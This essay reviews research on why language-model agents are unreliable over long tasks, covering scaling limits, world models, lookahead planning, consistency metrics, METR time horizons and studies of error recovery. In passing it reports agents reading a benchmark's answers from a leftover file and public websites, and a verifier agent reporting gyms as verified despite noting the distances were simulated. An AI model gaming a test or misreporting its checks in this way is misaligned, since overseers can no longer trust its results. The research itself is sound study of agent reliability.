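Coveney and Succi think errors will fall far too slowly. In *The wall confronting large language models* (July 2025), they wrote that raising the reliability of language models to the standards of scientific inquiry is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They argue that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, severely limit how far models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. For example, if errors shrank with the tenth root of computing power, cutting them tenfold would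 take ten billion times as much computing power. They also suspect that the mechanism that gives these models much of their ability to learn makes errors pile up.

Coveney and Succi were predicting the reliability of language models and didn't discuss agents, but an agent's actions are a language model's outputs, so the prediction carries over. So far the prediction fits agents' record on METR's tasks poorly. The best models' 50% horizon grew roughly tenfold or more in the fifteen months after GPT-5, because developers improved training methods as well as adding computing power. However, a 50% success rate is far below the standards of science, and Coveney and Succi could still be right about reliability close to 100%.

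### The world-model claim

LeCun also claims that reliable action requires a world model, an internal model that predicts what an action will cause. This claim doesn't depend on the formula. In the interview with Fridman, he described how an agent would use such a model. The agent represents the present state and imagines a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that sequence would lead to. The agent then searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome comes closest to its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s.

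An agent running a shop could use a good world model to foresee, before granting a discount, that other customers would hear of it and ask for the same. LeCun says he cannot imagine an agentic system that can't anticipate the consequences of its own actions, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers language models a dead end and has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build world models at his company AMI.

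He has repeated the claim in his most recent statements. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he thinks next-word prediction excels at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. Another account of the talk, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), reports that he acknowledged AI can prove theorems but said robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), published on November 30, covers an interview in which he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

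LeCun has retreated from his position in 2024, when his Harvard slides listed planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. Agents now use tools routinely, and he counts mathematics among the models' strengths.

One of his supporting arguments has also become weaker. He compares the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a child has seen by the age of four. In the Harvard slides, the child had seen 50 times as much. In his latest version, the two are about equal, at some 100 terabytes each, because training sets have grown and he has cut his estimate of what the optic nerve carries from 20 megabytes a second to two. Neither comparison shows that text leaves out what a shop agent needs, because nearly everything in its job reaches it as messages, prices and stock counts.

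A 2024 study that 蒋 describes is better evidence about agents. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys without a usable map of the city. This failure is an example of brittleness, although a small model trained only on directions is a poor guide to a general one.

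The claim is hard to test partly because people use the term "world model" so loosely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told 蒋's source that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows exactly what such a model should represent. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, the Google physicist Adam Brown defended next-token prediction by comparing it with evolution, which also follows a very simple rule.

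Errors compound in world models too. LeCun's recent paper on H-JEPA, a layered world model, acknowledges that a single-layer model accumulates prediction errors on long tasks and must search through ever more possible actions, according to 字母榜's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026). His remedy is to plan at several levels. Someone travelling from New York to Paris, for example, first decides to fly, then works out how to get to the airport, and thinks about the stairs only on reaching them. Each level needs far fewer steps than a plan made entirely of footsteps. In 2024 LeCun said nobody knew how to train a system to do this, and 字母榜 calls H-JEPA the first complete, reproducible version.

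### An experiment on looking ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that agents perform worse because they do not consider consequences. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, they argue that an agent reasoning step by step tends to pick whatever looks best at the time, and that a poor early choice then does lasting damage.

Most of their tests used knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts connected by links. To answer a question, the agent starts at one item and chooses links to follow, one at a time, until it reaches the answer. The questions came from three standard sets, WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA. For each question, the researchers supplied a piece of the graph guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, so the agent could not fail for lack of information. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024.

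They compared four ways of choosing:

- Step by step: the agent takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search: it keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the sum of the same immediate scores.
- Lookahead: it simulates two steps beyond each option before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method: the language model proposes up to eight links, a program simulates 16 possible continuations up to three steps deep, and the model scores the continuations as wholes. The program passes these scores back to the first links, takes the best one and then plans afresh.

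They also marked certain first moves as traps. A trap scores well immediately but puts the answer out of reach or much further away.

| Measure | Step by step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

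Accuracy rose in the same order. On CWQ, averaged over all the models and two agent designs, it was 59.8% for step-by-step choice, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored higher with FLARE than GPT-4o did with step-by-step choice in five of six comparisons, and 0.1 points lower in the sixth.

Beam search fell into even more traps than step-by-step choice, because considering more routes helps little when the agent ranks them all by the same short-sighted score. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. Some traps cut off the answer by design, which makes the second result less striking.

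The tasks are also very short. WebQSP questions need one or two links and CWQ questions usually two to four, so a first error at step 1.6 is early only within a route of a few steps. The experiment shows how a bad first choice can ruin a short route, but it doesn't test what happens over 6,000 actions.

The paper backs its results with proofs. The simplest uses an example with two options, A and B, where A has the higher immediate score but leads nowhere, and B leads to a reward one step later. An agent that goes by the immediate score always takes A, and because the reward can be any size, the loss can be too. Beam search fails in the same way if there are more decoys like A than routes it can keep. Looking one step ahead finds the reward, but an appendix proves that any fixed amount of lookahead has the same weakness when the rewards lie just beyond it. In the worst case, an agent that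 looks three steps ahead on a 100-step task misses at least 24 rewards.

These are worst cases, each built to defeat a particular way of scoring actions. If an agent's scores already reflected the long-term value of each action, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy, and the agent would not need to search. Whether language models score actions this way is an empirical question, and the answer can change with training.

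### Search as an addition

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* doesn't support LeCun's position that language models need replacing. In FLARE, a language model still proposes the moves and judges the results. The improvement came from a search program around it, which makes FLARE a kind of scaffold. FLARE also uses many tokens, about 21,000 per question with the smallest model. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that generating many candidate answers and selecting the best was horribly inefficient, and that a system should refine one abstract plan instead. His objection there is to the amount of computation, and the experiment didn't compare FLARE with the kind of system he proposes.

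Training may improve agents about as much as search does. Wang, Wu and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. An ordinary step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. They credit that model with partial lookahead, but it had no separate planner. They still regard explicit planning as necessary for coherent behaviour over long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.4 points between the trained model and the agent using FLARE.

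Some familiar failures also persisted with search. When the researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and question set, FLARE had the fewest bad early choices, but looping and stopping too soon made up a larger share of its remaining failures.

The experiment supports the more modest part of LeCun's claim, that agents act better when they can foresee the results of their actions. But the search program had the true rules of each environment, so it always simulated the consequences of its moves correctly. Nobody has such rules for a shop's customers and suppliers. An agent running a shop would have to predict their behavior from experience, whether it used a language model or one of LeCun's designs, and its errors would build up over a month unless it kept checking its predictions against what happened.

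## The view that ability has grown faster than reliability

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to keep improving quickly and don't regard language models as a dead end. But they claim that agents become dependable much more slowly than they become capable, and that the organisations that would use them are also slow to change. If they are right, an agent may be able to do every job in a shop and still be unfit to run the shop unsupervised.

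Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. With Rishi Bommasani, they restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They accept that AI will transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine the pace more than the technology does. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how to make trials faster, whereas others treat the delay as settling the argument. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones.

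Unreliability gives organisations a good reason to adopt agents slowly, because they have to answer for individual failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible, regardless of the chatbot's average accuracy, and ordered it to pay damages.

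A person who reviews an agent's work can catch many such mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their uneven reliability. They argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not act alone.

### How an average hides unreliability

An agent with a 90% success rate might handle nine kinds of request perfectly and always fail at the tenth, or it might fail one time in ten at every kind. A shop owner could use the first agent by sending the tenth kind of request to a person, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

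Two measures, both averaged across tasks, help to tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for jobs such as customer service, where the agent gets only one attempt per customer.

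If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Pass@2 is 27/28, because only one of the 28 pairs consists of two failures.

If every attempt at every task succeeds independently with probability 90%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But a 90% average can arise in other ways.

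| How the 90% average arises | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | over 99.99% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest succeed half the time | 80% | 99.9% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, the rest always fail | 90% | 90% |

A pass^8 of 43% is the lowest possible with a 90% average. Pass^8 is higher if some tasks are harder than others, and it reaches 90% if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

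In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow a written policy while changing orders or bookings. A program then checks whether the final database is correct. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged the first separately, which used up the only exchange the policy allowed for that order. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training reliable tool-using agents, still uses the measure, both on τ-bench and on a version with more varied customers.

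On most of METR's software tasks, GPT-5 either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, a pattern closer to the bottom row of the table. This consistency helps its owner only if somebody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

### Testing 15 models five times over

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton set out to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline requests because earlier research had found errors in them.

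Each model attempted every task five times, with sampling randomness turned off where the developer allows this. Outcome consistency for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

Robustness was measured by rerunning the tasks with small changes and dividing the new success rate by the old one. GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. In other runs, a program made some tool calls fail, or changed the names of data fields and the format of times. Each agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

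Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Five of the 15 agents, from the least to the most accurate, give an idea of the range:

| Average success | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Telling successes from failures | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
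| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The overall score is the average of consistency (which also covers the agent's actions and costs), robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Over two years of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while average success climbed steadily on both. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

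### What improved and what didn't

Consistency has improved little. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistency, about what an agent would score if it succeeded half the time, at random, on a fifth of the tasks and got the same result every time on the others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order.

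The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on consistency because it fails most tasks every time. An agent becomes less consistent by this measure when it starts to succeed occasionally at tasks it used to fail, even though it has improved. Some of the flatness in the trend could come from agents passing through this stage on harder tasks.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format, but the failure test was mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail, then, according to the published pseudocode, retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent. Rewording the requests lowered scores more. The 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96, with modest gains in the latest models, and the most accurate agent lost a tenth of its successes.

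Newer models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but they have not become consistently better at telling which tasks they got wrong. A shop agent that is 80% sure of every order and right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the owner decide which orders to check. The researchers measured this second ability by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. Scores generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA they stagnated, and in some of the newest models they got worse.

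### Is the improvement really small?

The contrast between fast-rising ability and nearly flat reliability depends partly on how the Princeton group scores reliability. The overall score includes robustness, which was high from the start, so it had limited room to rise. From the least accurate agent to the most reliable one, the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%, a factor of 3.3, while the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Reliability still lags ability when both are measured by how far they fall short of perfect, but by much less.

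The overall score can also overstate how reliable newer models are. It includes the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result. An agent that always claimed to be certain would score exactly its own success rate, so this part of reliability rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at predicting its own failures. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.81.

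The researchers later corrected two errors. The formula in the paper's first version gave a consistency of zero to any task with mixed results, so the reported range of 30% to 75% was too low. They also found that agents were reading GAIA's answers in a leftover file or on public websites, and blocked access to both. The general trend held after these corrections and after newer models were added.

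In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their data reaches 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe the projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that reliability might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents will reach it on their current course. For the invented shop with 1,200 messages a month, 99% accuracy would mean 12 mishandled messages a month, 99.9% about one a month, and 99.999% one every seven years.

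The study's tasks take minutes, so it cannot show how inconsistency builds up over a month. It also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks and stops at mid-2026. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those newer models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, but that test measures quality and provides little evidence about consistency.

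### The reply from 80% horizons

People who expect brittleness to fade can point out that METR's 80% horizons have grown at much the same pace as its 50% horizons. If reliability were being left behind, the 80% horizon should fall further and further behind the 50% one. On METR's fitted curve, the horizon for any success rate p is

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. The ratio between two horizons depends only on β, so if the slope stays the same from model to model, horizons at every success rate grow equally fast.

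The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has varied between models. In the figures that tdo relayed in August 2025, it was 4.6 for OpenAI's o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5. For Opus 4.6, on the newer task suite, it was roughly 11, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. This looks like the gap that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, but the ratio is sensitive to failures on short tasks. It fell to about four when Barry, in the March analysis for METR (2026), changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes.

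A few failures on easy tasks therefore account for most of the apparent widening of the gap. That is a statistical reason for caution. But it would be odd to leave these failures out when asking whether reliability has kept up, because occasional failures on easy tasks are what an owner means by unreliability.

Equal growth rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between two and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its 80% horizon while that horizon is in this range. The model's 50% horizon, already past 30 minutes, needs a larger improvement to grow by the same factor.

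### Why a 99% horizon is hard to measure

A 99% horizon would settle more of this argument, but METR would need many more short tasks to measure one, and it is hard to design them and get reliable human times for them. A tester needs about 300 independent successes without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't help much, because an agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again.

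If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks contained errors.

The fitted curve cannot replace the missing data either. For Opus 4.6, it implies a 99% horizon of roughly 15 to 20 seconds, which is shorter than GPT-5's half a minute even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is five times as long. With Barry's altered data, the 99% figure for Opus 4.6 becomes about four minutes. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend as the others, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

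### A lasting gap or a delay

If reliability is only delayed, it should arrive on a rough schedule. With GPT-5's slope held constant, the time between a model reaching a given task length at 50% and a later model reaching it at a higher rate would be:

| Success rate | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 9 months |
| 99% | 2.9 years | 2.4 years |
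| 99.9% | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve well past the data and are only illustrations. But they show that both views are consistent with agents being unreliable today, since even with steady progress, years would pass between the first agent that can often do a job and the first that nearly always does it.

The most useful test would run several hundred carefully checked short tasks, many times each, on every new generation of models. If the failure rate on easy tasks kept falling by a similar factor each time, reliability would only be lagging behind ability. If the gap were lasting, the failure rate would level off, and newer models would solve ever longer tasks while still failing, say, one five-minute task in fifty. People also keep failing some easy tasks. One of Barry's alternative curves capped success at 99.5%, inspired by research in which people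 failed trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.

Researchers could also compare old and new models at equal accuracy by giving the new ones harder tasks. If the new models were no more consistent and no better at spotting their own failures, greater ability alone would not be producing reliability, though deliberate training still might. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration improved because developers trained for it, but they can't confirm this from outside the companies. If consistency also rose once developers trained for it, the gap would have come from developers' priorities rather than a limit of language models.

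The claim about organisations needs different evidence. If agents met a company's standard for unsupervised work but the company still required a person to approve every order, the company's own policy would be causing the remaining delay.

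## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and there are two broad explanations. One is that longer tasks have more steps, so an agent that makes mistakes at a steady rate has more chances to ruin the task. The other is that agents may leave early mistakes in place and build on them. For example, an agent running a shop may record an order that never went through, then plan a week's sales around it. Models that make fewer mistakes will be enough if the error rate is the main problem, but if the main problem is repair, agents also have to notice a mistake, undo its effects and return to a workable plan. A model could get better at single steps without getting better at this.

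### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea of a steady error rate into a model that METR's data can test. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon finishes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks, so the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The reasoning is that a task consists of steps, any of which can end the attempt. It makes no difference how one divides the task up, because an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row. This is LeCun's independent-error formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

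Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 137 minutes, it predicts 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. Other language models show a similar mismatch. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the retitled version of METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times shorter.

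*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model that doesn't divide tasks into steps. It treats each attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, and measures the task's strength by t, the time a human needs to complete it. The agent's chance of winning is h/(h + t), where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Longer tasks are harder in this model even though errors don't accumulate during an attempt.

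In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, p = e^(−(t/λ)^k). With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with a smaller k the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With GPT-5's 50% horizon held at 137 minutes, the three models predict:

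| Model of failure | GPT-5's 80% horizon | Its chance on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (half-life) | 44 minutes | 9% |
| Task as opponent | 34 minutes | 22% |
| Falling risk (k = 0.6) | 21 minutes | 23% |
| METR's fitted curve | 25 minutes | 26% |

Ord also noted that k had barely changed as models improved over several generations. Nearly all the progress came from λ, which stretches the whole curve. This suggests that newer models fail less throughout a task, with the risk spread over the task in much the same way as before.

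### Why the curve cannot settle the question

If an agent's risk of failure were lower in its third hour than in its first, that would count against the idea that mistakes pile up, but the measured risk may fall only because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, with a constant risk within every task. After an hour, it has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so the attempts still going are mostly easy ones and the average risk is lower.

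Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Any curve of METR's shape with a slope β of 1 or less could come equally well from tasks that each have a constant risk or from tasks in which the risk rises. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, which shows how much tasks differ. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would pass all six of METR's attempts on only one task in 64.

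Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, because both require it to survive two hours of the same risk. If two successes at the shorter task are more common than one at the longer task, the risk rises within the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five best models on the older task suite, the results suggested a rising risk.

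On the newer suite, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten best models showed a rising risk. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, the data would show the same rising risk.

The gap between Ord's 44 minutes and METR's 25 also depends on how the curve is fitted. METR produced its figures before March 2026, when it removed the penalty that had flattened its curves. Zhao's fit gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11, which makes its 50% horizon about 3.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, close to the ratio of 3.1 that the half-life model predicts. The half-life model may therefore describe GPT-5 better than it first seemed to, but these fits don't show what happens inside a run.

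### When a model's own errors are in its context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined what happens within a run, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the correct total is 40 after "apple" and 25 after "chair".

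In one test, seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted many more turns than small ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

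Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

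When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate on turn 100, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history made all of these models less accurate, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

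Reasoning training removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did just as well on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or they may have worked out each turn from scratch, since their written reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models without this training, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

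In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't get past six.

These results compare model sizes and training methods in 2025, not successive generations of models. They support scaling in the broad sense, which includes reinforcement learning, but are evidence against the idea that size alone will cure brittleness. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the household simulation ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. But the addition task leaves little to repair, because a model can add the next number correctly even if it ignores its history. A shop agent that ignores its history will order the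 same item twice.

### From a wrong step to a failed task

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on established benchmarks: 1,851 on terminal tasks (which they call computer use), 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. The software and terminal runs came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. The biology runs also included some newer models, such as GPT-5.5. People marked the first mistake in each run, and every step of the software and terminal runs is also labeled correct or incorrect.

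A wrong step made another wrong step far more likely. In software, agents went wrong after 3.0% of correct steps and 40.4% of wrong ones. In computer use the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Interpreting these rates depends heavily on whether they cover all runs or only failed ones. The paper doesn't specify which, but its other figures can be used to check.

In Miranda's two-state model, the long-run share of wrong steps is e/(e + r). For software that is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%.

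| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step after a correct one (e) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Correct step after a wrong one (r) | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| Share of wrong steps these rates imply | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps labelled wrong in all runs | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a stretch of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Runs with a mistake that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |

The implied shares are close to the actual shares across all 2,416 software and terminal runs, including successful ones. The share would be much higher in the failed runs alone, so the rates most likely describe agents in general, not just those whose runs failed.

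At these rates, a 100-step software run has only about a 5% chance of containing no wrong step, and a 100-step computer-use run about 0.4%. Agents seem to return to correct steps after about two wrong ones on average, but only 19% of the computer-use runs with a mistake succeeded. A correct step after a wrong one may not repair anything, because the annotators judged each step by the evidence the agent had at the time. For example, a shop agent that has recorded a delivery on the wrong day can then answer ten customers sensibly while the wrong date stays in its notes.

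The two-state model leaves out the common situation in which an agent takes reasonable steps after something has already gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

These figures also allow a rough comparison of the damage done by mistakes and by the failure to repair them. Of the 1,851 computer-use runs, 829 contained a mistake, and about 670 of those failed. Halving the number of runs with a mistake would cut these failures to about 335, while raising the recovery rate from 19% to the 72% seen in software would cut them to about 230. This is only arithmetic, since the two kinds of work differ, but it shows how many failures better recovery could prevent even if the error rate stayed the same.

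Noticing a mistake didn't help much by itself. In software, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not their written reasoning acknowledged the mistake. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of work to feedback. A programming agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, and from a passing test that the repair worked. Without an error message or other visible sign, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

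The overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects computer-use runs, which made up about three quarters of the runs with a mistake. A different mix of tasks would have produced a very different average. This analysis also doesn't explain the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake.

### Which mistakes start the trouble

Rahman and colleagues used two language models to sort 6,967 mistakes with a codebook of 88 types in ten families. The models agreed fairly well on the family but poorly on the exact type, so only the broad results are reliable. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of mistakes, and planning errors made up another 24%, but about two thirds of the faulty actions resulted from an earlier mistake. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the trouble began with an error of reasoning or planning.

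Rahman and colleagues classified every mistake in runs that averaged about 30 steps, and memory errors accounted for only 1.2% of the mistakes. This seems to conflict with what Wang, Bai and colleagues found across more than 3,100 runs on the HORIZON benchmark, where planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. But the two studies counted different things. Wang, Bai and colleagues deliberately lengthened tasks and could give one failed run several labels.

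Wang, Bai and colleagues concluded that scaling models alone would not make agents reliable on long tasks. Their evidence can't establish this, because they tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, which belong to roughly one generation. They also checked their automated judge against people on only 40 runs. Rahman and colleagues' evidence can't establish the claim about scaling either, because they pooled their models instead of following one family through successive releases.

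Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in a run. The large models they tried as judges found it in at most 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Scout did better. When they used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 8.4 percentage points, to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on the software benchmark SWE-bench (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and on the biology tasks (3.1 points, to 53.2%).

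Choosing among finished attempts improves the result without repairing any of them. This works for a programmer, who can have five agents attempt the same fix and discard four, but not for a shop owner, who can't repeat a month of business. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could also interrupt a run as soon as it goes wrong, which would be more useful to the shop, but they didn't test this.

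### Warnings that agents do not act on

Agents often have evidence that they are wrong but don't act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents from two public collections, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In one run involving gyms, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

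An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31%. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

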